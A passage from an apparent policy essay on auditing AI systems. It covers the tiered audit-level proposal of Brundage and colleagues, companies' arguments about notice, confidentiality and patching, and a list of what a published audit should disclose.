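| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, interviews and partial access to models | Negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
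| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, except by entirely new methods | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. The costs are rough guesses, and an audit of a lender's model should be much cheaper.

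From level 2 upwards, auditors would check that the model they test is the one the company has deployed. Level 1, the minimum, does not include this check. Like a cryptographic proof, the check would not rule out every change made only for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, but someone has to identify those companies before the audit, and a company that plans to deceive has a strong reason to ask for level 1.

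The proposal treats a company's silence very differently than New York's law does. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. At the higher levels, auditors would also track the company's use of computing power to find models it had not mentioned, and staff could earn rewards for reporting concealment. The rewards are promising because staff usually know about a change long before an outsider could measure it.

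### The companies' case

Companies have practical reasons to want notice of an audit. An auditor may need secure accounts, staff to interview and engineers who can explain the logs, all of which take time to arrange. The Danish hospital trial, which found no benefit from surprise inspections, also supports the companies' case. But a company can prepare for an audit without knowing when the auditor will measure or which cases will count. For example, the two sides could agree on access in January and let the auditor choose any week in the following year. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests. Notice matters much less if the auditor uses past decisions, provided that the auditor chooses the period and the company cannot edit its records.

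Companies have the strongest case for confidentiality over model weights, security arrangements and users' personal data, because a leak could cause more harm than the audit prevents. Vendors in New York raised similar concerns when auditors asked for data. Brundage and colleagues propose methods that companies already use when considering a merger, such as supervised rooms and separate teams for sensitive material. The company could publish a summary, along with the auditor's statement that it is fair. With these precautions, there is little reason to hide test dates or version names, which reveal almost nothing about how a model works.

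A company may also fear that publishing a bad result will expose it to lawsuits that competitors avoid by publishing nothing, and New York's experience suggests this fear is reasonable. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would make it harder to withhold only the bad ones, but it would not affect an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it.

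The companies' best argument is that they need to be free to patch quickly. A developer that discovers a way around its safeguards should not leave users exposed while it waits for an auditor to test the repair. Cancelling every certificate after an update would also discourage the repairs that audits are supposed to produce. But the company can install the patch at once, save the old version and tell the auditor what changed. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the certificate would carry a warning or a lower rating until the auditor had reviewed the change.

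They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a review, and a simple threshold would work badly. Suppose the auditor of the lender with the 20-point gap tests 400 new applicants after each update and repeats the full audit if the gap moves by more than 5 points. Chance alone would trigger a repeat almost half the time. Testing the same 400 applicants each time would avoid most of these false alarms, but the company might learn to recognise those applicants. An auditor could use the same applicants to detect a change and new ones to confirm it.

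### What a published audit should disclose

Most of the information that readers need to judge an audit would fit on a single page:

- The exact version the auditor tested, including its settings and filters, and whether ordinary users had the same one at the time.
- The dates on which the company learned of the audit and the auditor collected the answers, and the period covered by any past decisions.
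- The changes the company made between learning of the audit and the report's publication, whether the auditor checked them, and any later change or reversal.
- Who chose the cases and the period, what the auditor left out, and how many other samples or versions the company tried first.
- The date or kind of change that requires a new audit, who must report such a change, and where to find the earlier reports.
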